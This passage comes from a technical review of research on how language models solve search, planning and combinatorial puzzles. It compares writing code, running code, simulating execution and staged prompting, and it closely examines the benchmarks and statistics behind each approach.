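MSMT mostly removed the problem. In Trampoline Matrix, 57% of its answers were feasible and 53% were correct. The `initialize` functions that GPT-4 wrote along with the A* functions for the trampoline and city puzzles still begin with an empty list, but the ones it wrote afterwards for harder instances begin with the starting point. Giving GPT-4 the problem statement again, with the A* function already written, seems to have been enough for it to correct the omission.

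### A* programs that lose A*'s guarantee

With MSMT, every correct answer was optimal in four problem types, and most were in two others. In Coin Exchange, Water Jug, Color Sorting and Magic Square, no correct answers were optimal.

GPT-4's heuristics explain most of this. For these four types, they all overestimate the remaining cost, so A* is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution. The water jug heuristic adds up the missing liters. One instance starts 914 liters short of its goal, so the heuristic returns 914, although every action costs 1 however much water it moves. The magic square heuristic adds up what is missing from a row, a column and a diagonal that all share the center cell, so it counts that cell three times. In each case GPT-4 wrote a comment arguing that the heuristic was admissible.

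The coin program shows how such a program can look right. It has the two mistakes already described, in the opening coin and the heuristic, and it also leaves the tax on the latest coin out of the sum used to order the queue. Given the five coins of the earlier example, it extends 9, then 5, then 3, and still returns the optimal (3, 9).

GPT-4's program found the best answer by luck. If the tax on the 9 rises from 3 to 20, the best answer becomes (8, 4), with a tax of 6, but the program still returns (3, 9), which now has a tax of 21.

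At least one of the hand-written examples has this problem too. The water jug program in the prompt estimates the remaining actions by repeatedly filling each bucket with the largest jug that fits, and the estimate is labeled admissible in a comment. For a bucket of 18 liters and jugs of 10, 9 and 1, the estimate is eight actions, although two jugs of 9 are enough. GPT-4 can't have copied the error into its coin and water jug programs, because the prompts for those types contained no examples from their own category.

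A heuristic that overestimates usually makes the search finish sooner, because the program gives little weight to the cost so far and favors states that seem close to the goal. This probably helped the coin and water jug programs reach 95% correct. They worked well for a user who needs any valid solution, but someone who relied on the comments and assumed the answers were optimal would have been wrong every time.

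Borazjanizadeh and colleagues sorted the infeasible results into six kinds: programs that did not compile, ran out of time, found nothing, returned the wrong type of data, broke the puzzle's rules, or were left unfinished by GPT-4. Compared with zero-shot code, A* prompting produced more programs that did not compile but fewer that broke the rules. MSMT then sharply reduced the kinds of failure that its tests can detect. Silent failures still pass, because the tests cannot distinguish a wrong list of the right type from a correct one.

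### How many programs the 57% rests on

MSMT splits the program into two functions, filters out code that fails the tests, and lets GPT-4 try again. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the jump from about 17% to 57.1% reflects their combined effect and doesn't show that splitting the program helped.

Replacing one of the four examples in the prompt with a problem from the same category as the target led to at most 15 more solved instances, with the largest gain in Consecutive Grid. GPT-4 did better with four examples than with two or three.

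MSMT also apparently used a single A* function for all of the roughly 100 instances of a problem type, whereas with zero-shot code and A* prompting, GPT-4 wrote a new program for every instance. The appendix prints one such function for each type and, for a harder instance, only a new `initialize`. It also gives one successful attempt per type, such as the third for Restricted Sorting and the 13th for Consecutive Grid.

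If so, the 1,107 results come from just 11 A* functions, and a mistake in one of them can make the answers wrong for a whole puzzle type. The function for Restricted Sorting, the clearest case, passed all three tests but got none of the instances right. It takes blocks from the end of each list, although the puzzle statement puts the top of the stack at the beginning. Its goal test also accepts blocks of one shade spread over several stacks, which the puzzle forbids.

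Some mistakes affect only some instances of a problem type. The Traffic function compares routes by their current location and ignores which districts they have visited. When two routes reach the same crossroads, it can discard the slower one even if only that route has stopped in a required district. This does no harm when the direct route passes through every required district anyway, which may partly explain why the function still solved 60% of the instances.

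Because instances share functions, the 57.1% average is much less certain than it would be with 1,107 independent results. Its standard error is about 10 percentage points with the 11 problem types as the sample, rather than about 1.5. A second run with 11 new functions could give quite different results. GPT-4 might write a better sorting function, or a coin function that fails on every instance.

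MSMT's lead over zero-shot code still holds after this correction, because MSMT did better on ten of the eleven types and both scored zero on the other. The five-point gain from A* prompting alone does not hold, because its standard error across types is about 9 points.

### o1 on the same puzzles

A later version of the paper adds o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI introduced in 2024. It solved just under 19% of the instances with zero-shot text and about twice as many, 38.2%, with zero-shot code. Its zero-shot text score was higher than GPT-4's score with zero-shot code and about the same as GPT-4's score with A* prompting.

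Borazjanizadeh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 with MSMT scored higher than o1, but the two models were prompted differently. GPT-4 had four example programs, a set of tests and repeated attempts, while o1 had no examples and only one attempt. When both models had the same zero-shot code prompt, o1 solved more than three times as many instances as GPT-4.

The researchers did not try the A* prompts on o1 because the prompts were too long for its limited context. They also assumed that MSMT was unnecessary for a model that already uses extra computation on each answer. However, more than 60% of o1's programs failed to produce a correct answer, and running a program to see whether it works gives a model information that it can't get by thinking for longer.

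GPT-4's failure in text had more to do with its training than with any fixed limit on models of this kind. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored under 1% and o1 scored nearly 19%, although both produce text one token at a time. NasimBrz's *Dataset Card for SearchBench* attributes the difficulty to this architecture, which makes backtracking hard, but long written reasoning gives a model room to go back on a choice. GPT-4's 1.4% is therefore a poor guide to the performance of the reasoning models of 2026.

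## Is the gain from writing code or from running it?

GPT-4 did far better on SearchBench when it wrote programs than when it answered in text, but a program differs from a direct answer in two ways. The model expresses its solution in Python instead of English, and a computer carries out the steps instead of the model. Either change could explain the gain. If writing code helps the model organize its reasoning, code is useful even to someone who can't run it. If the model reasons equally well in both languages but makes mistakes carrying out the steps, code is useful only with a computer to run it.

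### Word problems as programs

Two groups introduced the method in November 2022, on tasks much simpler than search. In *PAL* (Program-Aided Language Models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex a few word problems, each with a short Python program that solves it. One problem asks how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels for $3 each. In a chain of thought, the model works out that she spends $15 and has $8 left. With PAL, it writes `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` and `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`, and Python does the arithmetic.

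On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Codex solved 19.7% when it answered immediately, 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to about 23% with a chain of thought and to 61.2% with PAL. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's reasoning was nearly identical for the original and altered questions, so most of the failures were in the arithmetic.

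The harder questions favor PAL somewhat, because all but 50 of the 1,319 reference answers come from programs that PAL wrote. Some questions also no longer make sense. One has 9,318,738 red bumper cars in a rink with 75 cars in total, so the reference answer for the number of yellow cars is negative.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that asking for programs gave an average gain of about 12 percentage points over a chain of thought on eight sets of math and finance questions. On GSM8K, leaving the reasoning in English and correcting its arithmetic with a calculator raised Codex from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs. This suggests that arithmetic mistakes explain only about a quarter of the gain on GSM8K. The share may be larger, because Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's small effect to the rigid way it was applied to the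 text.

Both groups found that the way the model writes the program also matters. When Codex had to put the whole calculation into a single expression, it solved 47.8% of the problems in Gao and colleagues' test and 45.8% in Chen and colleagues'. Both scores are well below those for a chain of thought in English, even though Python still did the arithmetic. The intermediate lines of a program seem to help the model in the same way as the intermediate sentences of a chain of thought.

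### The model as interpreter

Gao and colleagues also tested Codex without the interpreter. It wrote the same kind of program but had to state the result itself, and it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems. They concluded that the main benefit comes from running the code.

The test was harsher than necessary because Codex had to give the answer right after the last line of code. A chain of thought includes the $15 Olivia spent before subtracting it from $23, but the program only defines `money_spent` as a product, so Codex had to do the whole calculation at once. The low score could be due to these missing intermediate values.

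*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compares the effects of writing a formal plan and executing it on math and logic problems. Models wrote a program or a set of logical formulas, then either answered at once or worked through it step by step. In a third variant, Python or an SMT solver executed the plan. For many models and datasets, writing the plan accounted for little of the gain over a direct answer without reasoning. Working through the plan step by step helped much more, and using the external tools worked better still in most settings.

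*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) splits the execution of a program between Python and the model. Python runs every line it can. If a line calls an undefined function, such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`, the model predicts the result and Python continues with the updated variables. For example, the model can judge whether each sentence in an essay is sarcastic while Python counts the ones that are.

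They compared this method with simpler ones on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 41 | 67 | 55 |
| Chain of thought | 71 | 74 | 72 |
| Code; the model states only the result | 50 | 63 | 57 |
| Code; the model tracks the variables | 58 | 68 | 63 |
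| Code; Python runs it | 80 | 18 | 48 |
| Code; the model fills in where Python fails | 95 | 74 | 84 |

Tracking the variables helped, but on algorithmic tasks the model still did worse when it simulated code than when it wrote a chain of thought in ordinary prose. In multi-step arithmetic, it scored 0% by tracking variables, 48% with a chain of thought and 100% when Python ran the code. Python alone did badly on language tasks because a program that could not run counted as a failure.

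The differences were smaller for GPT-4, which Li and colleagues tested without worked examples. It scored 78% with a chain of thought, 75% when it simulated its code and 82% when Python ran the code.

### One program, two executions

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two changes in a larger experiment. They obtained three answers to each problem:

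1. The model reasons in English, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
2. The model writes a Python program, works through its execution in text and gives an answer.
3. Python runs the program from the second method.

The last two answers come from the same program, so they differ only in how it is executed. The first two leave execution to the model, and their prompts are as similar as possible apart from the instructions about code.

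The 40 tasks include arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and NP-hard optimization. Tong and colleagues ran each of the 1,113 instances with three random seeds on six models: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave 20,034 sets of three answers.

The models answered 17.21% correctly in English, 17.37% by simulating code and 48.84% when Python ran the code. The difference between the first two is 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code instead of simulating it added 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71).

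Running the code improved the scores of all six models by 24 to 37 points. Writing code without running it had little effect, ranging from a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini to a gain of only 0.8 for Codestral, even though Codestral specializes in code.

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with operations on data structures, such as adding items to a queue and removing them. The average score across six models was 0.51 with the default prompt, 0.51 when the models had to write code and simulate its execution, and 0.73 when an interpreter ran the code. Two of the models gained only 0.02 and 0.06 from the interpreter.

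### Where the 31 points come from

Simulation can do worse than Python by misreading a correct program, but it can also do better by reaching the right answer despite a faulty one. Tong and colleagues express this balance with three quantities:

- C is the event that running the program gives the correct answer.
- e_C is the probability that the simulation gives a wrong answer when C occurs.
- r is the probability that the simulation gives the correct answer when C does not occur.

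Running the program fails with probability Pr(not C). The simulation fails if it gets a correct program wrong, which has probability Pr(C)e_C, or if the program is faulty and the simulation doesn't make up for it, which has probability Pr(not C)(1 − r). Subtracting the first risk from the second gives

Pr(C)e_C + Pr(not C)(1 − r) − Pr(not C) = Pr(C)e_C − Pr(not C)r.

The results can be arranged in the same way:

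| | Running it: correct | Running it: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation: correct** | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| **Simulation: wrong** | 33.08% | 49.55% |

The first term of the formula is 33.08% and the second is 1.61%, so the difference is 31.47 points. Dividing the first term by Pr(C) = 48.84% gives e_C ≈ 68%, so when the models simulated their own correct programs, they got the wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Dividing the second term by the remaining 51.16% gives r ≈ 3%. Even 3% may overstate how often a model corrects for a mistake in its code, because it can also ignore the program and answer directly from the problem.

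The formula is true by definition for any two ways of executing a program, so it doesn't explain why simulation fails. But it does show that, with the same programs and the same r, the model would match Python if e_C fell from 68% to about 3.3%.

About half of the answers were wrong even when Python ran the code. Of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% were silent, meaning the code finished without an error but gave a wrong answer. Another 12% were crashes, 9% were syntax errors, and 9% were timeouts.

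### NP-hard tasks

The gain from running the code varied a great deal between groups of tasks. Tong and colleagues group them by how the work grows with the size n of the input:

| Growth of the work | Tasks | Instances | English | Simulated code | Code run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| log n | 1 | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| n | 4 | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
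| n² | 16 | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard | 6 | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| n log n, n² log n or n³ | 10 | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running the code added 53 points on the tasks grouped as NP-hard, which make up about a third of the instances but contribute more than half of the overall gain. The group includes the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities) and integer linear programming (finding whole numbers that optimize a total under linear constraints). It also includes shortest-path tasks, which are not NP-hard in their usual form.

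Part of this advantage may come from existing solvers. The Python environment included the libraries SciPy and PuLP, so code could solve an integer linear program by describing it and calling a solver. A model that simulates this code has no steps to follow once it reaches the call, so it has to find the solution some other way, which is harder than tracing a loop.

The ten tasks in the last row provide no evidence either way, because every answer was wrong. Some of the tasks, such as sorting and finding a minimum spanning tree, have textbook solutions, so their zero scores are more likely to come from a mismatch with the expected output format than from a failure to write the algorithm.

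### Translating the code back into English

Tong and colleagues also checked whether reasoning in English contains useful information that code lacks. They had a model translate its programs into prose, then gave it the original question alone, with its own English reasoning, or with the translated program. They used 1,000 instances per model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 39.0% correctly with the question alone, 56.5% with its English reasoning and 52.0% with the translation. Tong and colleagues report no significant difference between the last two and conclude that the code contains comparable information. Finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that the two are equal. If we treat the scores as independent, the 4.5-point gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

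The result also depended on the translation prompt. In a smaller test, Haiku scored 55.7% with its own reasoning, 42.4% with a translation made without examples, and 50.0% with one made from five examples. The translations did worse in every version of the test. This may be because written reasoning can contain the results of intermediate calculations, while a program that nobody has run contains only instructions for obtaining them. The gap therefore need not mean that English leads to better algorithms.

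The same distinction limits the paper's theory, which divides a piece of reasoning into a core, which contains everything relevant to the answer, and wording, which is irrelevant to it. In this theory, the correct answer is a linear function of the core plus random noise. Prose and code share the same core, but the wording of prose has additional random variation.

Suppose that wording can be described by a single number and that a linear predictor gives it the weight v. Its expected squared error is then

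error from the core + v² × variance of the wording.

If the variance is 1 for code and 4 for prose, any predictor whose output depends on wording does worse on prose, while a predictor with v = 0 does equally well on both. Tong and colleagues prove that no linear predictor has a higher expected error on code than on prose, even when wording is described by many numbers.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that prose contains nothing useful that code lacks, which is the point in dispute. It also applies to fixed linear predictors, and language models are not linear. The measured tie between English and simulated code is much stronger evidence than the theorem.

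### Stronger models

Most of the six models were small or already dated in 2026. Tong and colleagues therefore ran 350 instances on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as well:

| Model | English | Simulated code | Code run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

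Running the code scores highest for both models, but the denominators differ, apparently because the scores leave out answers that the grading program couldn't read. If every missing answer counts as wrong, running the code still leads for GPT-5.4, with 50.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6 the order reverses, with 49.7% for English, 33.1% for simulated code and 30.6% for running Python. The Opus figures therefore don't show which method is best, since Opus may have done well with code only because the readable answers came from easier instances.

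Of two coding models tested on about the same number of instances, only one still gains from running code if missing answers count as wrong. Qwen3-Coder scored 26.9% by simulating code and 56.2% by running it, and the gain is still 21 points after this change. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 47.7% and 56.0%, but its gain disappears.

The main experiment also gave each model only one structured response in which to write the program, simulate it and answer. Reasoning models can use far more text, which let them carry out much longer calculations in Sinha and colleagues' addition task. An e_C of 68% is therefore specific to these models and this setup. All 40 tasks have exact answers that a program can check, and code can do worse than text on other kinds of task.

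Training can also improve simulation. *ReMind* (2025) found that none of five models could trace all of its own programs correctly, even though the programs worked. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to simulate programs step by step, including ones they had written, and this made them better at competitive programming. Such a model can check its code without an interpreter, although simulating a large search would still take a lot of text.

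## Does splitting the task into stages help?

It was unclear which part of MSMT raised GPT-4's score on SearchBench. The same is true of many other staged methods, such as refining a written strategy before coding it or formalizing a large puzzle in parts, because staged prompts tend to combine up to four changes. Each needs its own control:

| What the prompt adds | A comparison that would isolate it |
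|---|---|
| A fixed order of subtasks | The same instructions in another order, or in no particular order |
| A written plan before the answer | The same model with and without the plan |
| Extra samples | A one-stage prompt with as many model calls and the same rule for choosing among the results |
| Checks between stages | The same stages and number of attempts, but without the results of the checks |

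### Smaller problems first

In the first stage of *least-to-most prompting*, the model breaks a problem into easier subproblems. In the second, it solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried it by asking the model to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", and then only has to add a "g".

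Codex got 84.2% right on lists of four words with chain-of-thought prompting and 94.0% with least-to-most prompting. On lists of twelve words, the scores were 31.8% and 74.0%. A longer prompt doesn't explain the difference, because chain-of-thought prompting reached only 38.4% with eight examples instead of two.

SCAN is an even cleaner test, in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Both prompts contained the same examples of translated commands, but only least-to-most prompting had a stage for splitting up long commands. Least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 16.2% to 99.7%.

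On GSM8K math problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It rose six points on problems with at least five steps and fell two points on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues found that Codex could solve nearly all the problems it had missed when a person wrote the decomposition, and they remark that finding the right subproblems essentially solves the problem.

This matters for combinatorial problems, where a good way to split the task is rarely obvious. The answer for eleven words is part of the answer for twelve, but adding a twelfth city may completely change the shortest tour.

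Tushar Khot and colleagues proposed a related method, *decomposed prompting*, in the same year. It gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. An ordinary program can handle subtasks that don't need a language model, but the model still has to find a useful way to split the task.

### Self-Guiding Exploration

Iklassov, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guiding Exploration for Combinatorial Problems*, combine all four changes in one method, SGE. It uses the same general prompts for every problem:

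1. The model lists methods that could solve the problem. For a tour through several cities, these include always going to the nearest unvisited city, and integer linear programming.
2. For each method, it lists the steps.
3. For each step, it first judges whether the step is easy. If so, it carries the step out. If not, it applies the whole procedure to that step.
4. It gives feedback on each result and revises it. For a tour, it might suggest replacing two roads that cross.
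5. It combines the results of all the methods into a final answer.

With N methods of K steps each and no difficult steps, this takes 2 + N + 4NK calls. For three methods of four steps, that is 53 calls, close to the measured average of 58.32.

Iklassov and colleagues tested SGE on six tasks, using 100 random instances of each size, each with 5 to 30 items or cities. They compared it with direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, a refinement loop in which the model criticizes its own answer, and least-to-most prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting and the refinement loop had as many calls as SGE, and least-to-most prompting averaged 31.04 calls.

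The middle columns give GPT-4's reported improvement over direct prompting, in percent. The last column recalculates SGE's figures from the average costs as the percentage by which SGE lowered the cost:

| Task | Chain of thought | Refinement | Least-to-most | SGE | SGE, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning workers to jobs | 11 | 14 | 34 | 41 | 41 |
| Knapsack (packing the most value) | 15 | 17 | 52 | 70 | Not a cost |
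| Bin packing (using the fewest bins) | 14 | 17 | 40 | 75 | 43 |
| Traveling salesman | 14 | 16 | 38 | 72 | 42 |
| Routes for several vehicles | 14 | 17 | 37 | 72 | 42 |
| Job scheduling | 14 | 16 | 38 | 75 | 43 |

The recalculation is necessary because the reported figures follow two formulas. The paper defines the improvement as the saving divided by the cost with direct prompting. The assignment figure follows this definition, but the last four rows divide the saving by SGE's own, lower cost. Iklassov and colleagues report that SGE's advantage grows from the easy assignment problem to the NP-hard ones, but this growth disappears when the same formula is used for every row.

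Some of the reported averages are implausible. For 20 items, SGE used 20.22 bins on average and direct prompting used 34.32, although giving every item its own bin takes only 20. SGE's tours through 20 cities averaged 1,354, but visiting the cities in random order would average about 1,043 if the coordinates lie between 0 and 100, as the paper describes. Either the instances differ from the description or the averages measure something else.

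Giving both methods the same number of calls doesn't fairly control for extra samples, because the chain-of-thought prompt chose among its samples by majority vote. Majority voting works for a math problem with one right answer, but 58 attempts at a tour may produce 58 different tours, and voting doesn't identify the shortest. A fair control would compute the length of each tour and keep the shortest.

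GPT-4 could also run Python during these tests, so its SGE results are not purely direct answers. GPT-3.5 could not, and its 20-city tours were 9% shorter with SGE than with least-to-most prompting, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Iklassov and colleagues tested SGE only as a whole, so its lead over the other methods can't be attributed to any one phase.

### One model plans, another writes the code

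*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tests written plans much more directly. One model wrote a plan, and the same model or another turned it into a program. The plan was a short numbered list describing the data structures and operations, without code. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and every coder received the same three. As a control, the coders also worked without a plan.

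The problems were 175 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench. These are general programming tasks, so the results may not fully carry over to search problems.

Plans transferred well between models. In 27 of 44 pairings, a coder did at least as well with another model's plan as with its own. In nine of ten comparisons within groups of similar models, the same planner was best for every coder.

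The comparison with no plan at all is less favorable. These are percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Coder | No plan | Own plan | Plan from GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | 52.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

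Having a model write its own plan first doesn't reliably help. Across both benchmarks, it improved the model's score in only 11 of 28 cases and lowered it by 1.3 points on average. The large gains in the last column come from a stronger model working out the solution.

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' optional thinking modes, and their prompt forbade deliberation, so the planner had to commit to an approach at once. This may be why so many plans did harm, since a coder that follows a bad plan can fail on a problem it would otherwise have solved. A reasoning model that thinks before it writes its plan might do better.

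Handing the coding to a smaller model also lowers accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote the code itself, but Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% when it coded from Qwen3.5-27B's plans. That was still more than the 27.4% that Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size of Qwen3-4B, solved without a plan.

A model can write a good plan that it fails to code. One LiveCodeBench problem involves the smallest and largest elements of all selections of at most k numbers from a list. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed it without a plan. Qwen's plan was to sort the list and count how often each number is the smallest or largest, which avoids going through all the selections. If i numbers come before a given one in the sorted list, it is the largest in C(i, 0) + C(i, 1) + … + C(i, k − 1) selections, where C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from i. Qwen couldn't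 turn this plan into a working program, but Ministral could. Neither model succeeded with a plan from Ministral.

This is a single problem, but the average results are consistent with it. Ministral-3-8B was the better coder, and Qwen3-8B was the better planner regardless of which model wrote the code. But the best pairing of planner and coder solved 28.95% of LiveCodeBench problems, slightly less than the 29.14% that Ministral solved without a plan.

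### Constraint models, one section at a time

Formalizing a problem has a natural order, because variables must be defined before constraints can refer to them. In *Text2Model*, Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026) tested whether following this order helps. They asked GPT-5.2 to translate 1,318 problems into MiniZinc, a language that many constraint solvers can read. The plain prompt asked for the whole description at once, while the ordered prompt asked for parameters, variables, constraints and objective, in that order. Another version generated these sections over three calls and combined them in a fourth.

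Some versions added a repair call, which sent the error message back to GPT-5.2 if the description failed to run. A description counts as correct if the solver reaches the same objective value with it as with a reference description.

| Prompt | Calls | Ran | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1,094 | 848 |
| Ordered sections, one call | 1 | 1,163 | 913 |
| Ordered sections, separate calls | 4 | 1,141 | 904 |
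| One call, plus repair | 2 | 1,246 | 927 |
| One call, plus repair with MiniZinc's grammar | 2 | 1,271 | 956 |
| One call, plus both repairs | 3 | 1,271 | 949 |
| Separate calls, plus repair | 5 | 1,253 | 956 |

The ordered prompt led to 65 more solved problems than the plain one, but it also contained 15 rules for writing MiniZinc, such as giving every variable a range and checking that types match. Shuffling the four sections while keeping the rules would show whether the order matters.

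Comparing one call with four is more informative, since the order is the same and the rules are similar. The four separate calls solved nine fewer problems, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. On one group of 245 problems, fewer descriptions ran with a repair call than without one. A repair can hardly break a description that already runs, so GPT-5.2 must have written new descriptions for each version, and the totals therefore vary somewhat by chance.

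Older models were more sensitive to the prompt. On 110 problems that Kadıoğlu and colleagues had checked by hand, GPT-4 solved 19 with the plain prompt, 31 with ordered sections in one call, and 22 with separate calls. They concluded that too much splitting can hurt, because the model has trouble joining the pieces. GPT-5.2 solved 41, 42 and 37 of the same problems, respectively. The ordered prompt gave it almost no benefit on these 110 problems, though the benefit remained on the other 1,208.

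With the grammar included, repair got 108 more descriptions to run, but only 43 more were correct. The number that ran but gave a wrong result rose from 250 to 315, so repair turned some crashes into silent failures. An error message can point to a missing declaration, but not to a constraint that the model left out or misunderstood.

The repair call gives GPT-5.2 a second attempt as well as the error message. Separating the two effects would require letting it try again without seeing the message. The effect of the grammar is better controlled, because both versions with a single repair used two calls and returned the error message. The version with the grammar solved 29 more problems, although the wording of the two repair prompts also differed in other ways.

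### One whole program against many small steps

In *LocationReasoner* (Koda, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), splitting the work made the results much worse. Each task is to find all the zones of a city that meet certain conditions, such as having at least three parking lots. GPT-4o either wrote one Python program for the whole query or worked in a ReAct loop, one action at a time. An action could be a call to a supplied function or a piece of Python code, so both methods involved running code. A third version added Reflexion, which lets the model review a failed attempt and try again.

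The table gives the percentage of about 300 Boston queries for which GPT-4o returned exactly the right set of zones:

| Queries | Whole program | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 71.3 | 39.8 | 32.4 |
| Medium | 55.2 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| Hard | 37.3 | 16.7 | 29.4 |
| All | 55 | 28 | 33 |

Koda and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods handle the query's conditions. A model that writes a whole program can consider all of them at once, while a model in a loop deals with them one by one and misses how they fit together.

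If this were the main cause, the gap should be small for simple queries, which usually have one condition, and grow with the number of conditions. Instead, whole programs' lead over ReAct with Reflexion shrank from 39 points on simple queries to 18 on medium ones and 8 on hard ones. Their lead over plain ReAct also narrowed, from 31 to 21 points. But plain ReAct's score fell from 56% of the whole-program score on simple queries to 45% on hard ones, which fits the explanation slightly better.

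The kind of mistake attributed to loops in the explanation also appears in whole programs. One query was for zones with fewer than three competitors *or* a large enough population nearby. The generated program filtered by competitors and then by population, so it dropped zones that met only the second condition.

A better explanation for the simple queries is that a loop gives the model more chances to do something unnecessary. When asked for a place to build a shopping mall with at least 200 parking spaces, GPT-4o looked up the parking capacities in its first step. It then searched for zones that already had a shopping mall, found none, and continued until it reached the limit of 30 steps. Unfinished runs can't fully explain the poor results, however, because GPT-4o with Reflexion returned an answer to 99% of the simple queries. Those answers contained an average of 27% of the valid zones,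 compared with 61% for whole programs, as would be expected if the model applied filters that weren't in the query.

Koda and colleagues also tried adding advice such as "think holistically" and "consider edge cases" to the prompt for whole programs. On 102 hard queries, Gemini 2.5 went from 46 to 50 correct answers, and Gemini 1.5 from 20 to 21. These gains are too small to support the explanation, and they did not test the advice on the loops. All the loop results come from GPT-4o, so they may not apply to later models trained to work in many steps.

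### Which stages have controlled evidence

There is good controlled evidence that decomposition helps only for tasks with obvious subproblems, such as SCAN. Controlled evidence on plans favors getting a plan from a stronger model over having a model write its own. In Text2Model, splitting an ordered prompt across several calls brought no measurable benefit.

A prompt with a fixed order of sections improved results, but it also added extra rules, so the order may not have caused the gain. SGE's phases also accompanied a gain without being shown to cause it, and its comparison doesn't show how much extra samples would achieve with a sensible way of choosing the best one.

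Returning an error message very likely helps a model produce code that runs, since the improvement was large and appeared whether the task used one call or several. How much it adds beyond a second attempt is unknown. For someone who wants a program or a solver description, the most defensible procedure is to ask for all of it in one call, run it, and return any errors. A separate verifier is still necessary to catch wrong answers from code that runs.

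## Many task types: where code loses to text, and which one models choose

Asking for a program only makes sense if the model's program is more likely to be right than its direct answer. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested this on 14 types of task that code can solve, from multiplication and counting letters to logic puzzles and robot planning. They tried up to seven ways of asking on six models. No single way of asking was best on every task for any model.

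### Seven ways of asking

The simplest prompt was the question alone. Another told the model to use only text, a third to use only code, and a fourth to reason first and then write code. Two more added the standard instructions of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, either next to the question or in the system prompt. These instructions tell the model when to suggest code. Three of the GPT models could also use OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run Python and read the output while it works on an answer.

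These are GPT-4o's scores on six of the tasks, in percent. The table leaves out AutoGen's system prompt, which rarely led GPT-4o to write code:

| Task | Question alone | Text | Code | Reasoning, then code | AutoGen, next to the question | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17 | 23 | 5 | 11 | 88 | 18 |
| BlocksWorld | 43 | 52 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 42 |
| BoxLift (robots team up to lift boxes) | 69 | 57 | 30 | 68 | 21 | 50 |
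| BoxNet (robot arms pass boxes to their goals) | 37 | 30 | 37 | 1 | 12 | 37 |
| Path planning for a robot | 65 | 44 | 71 | 76 | 79 | 54 |
| Logical deduction (ordering objects from clues) | 89 | 91 | 79 | 83 | 82 | 82 |

GPT-4o scored higher with the text prompt than with the code prompt on nine of the 14 tasks. Its averages were still almost equal, at 65% for text and 67% for code, because it scored much higher with code on multiplication, letter counting and path planning.

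The BlocksWorld scores are poor evidence about code, because GPT-4o replied to the code prompt in text 93% of the time, and all of its correct answers were in text. GPT-4o-mini did write a program for every problem. It scored 17% that way, compared with 38% in text and 40% when it reasoned before writing the program.

### Why the programs failed

Some tasks need a program with several parts that have to work together. One BoxLift problem has 20 boxes, five lifters with different strengths and a limit of eight steps. The program has to combine lifters for the heavy boxes, use each lifter only once per step, keep track of the remaining boxes and find a short schedule. GPT-4o's program never finished, but its text answer was partly right. Chen and colleagues mark answers as right or wrong on the other tasks but not on BoxLift and BoxNet, so these two scores may include partial credit. That would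 favor text, since a flawed schedule can get credit for the boxes it lifts, while a program that never finishes gets no credit.

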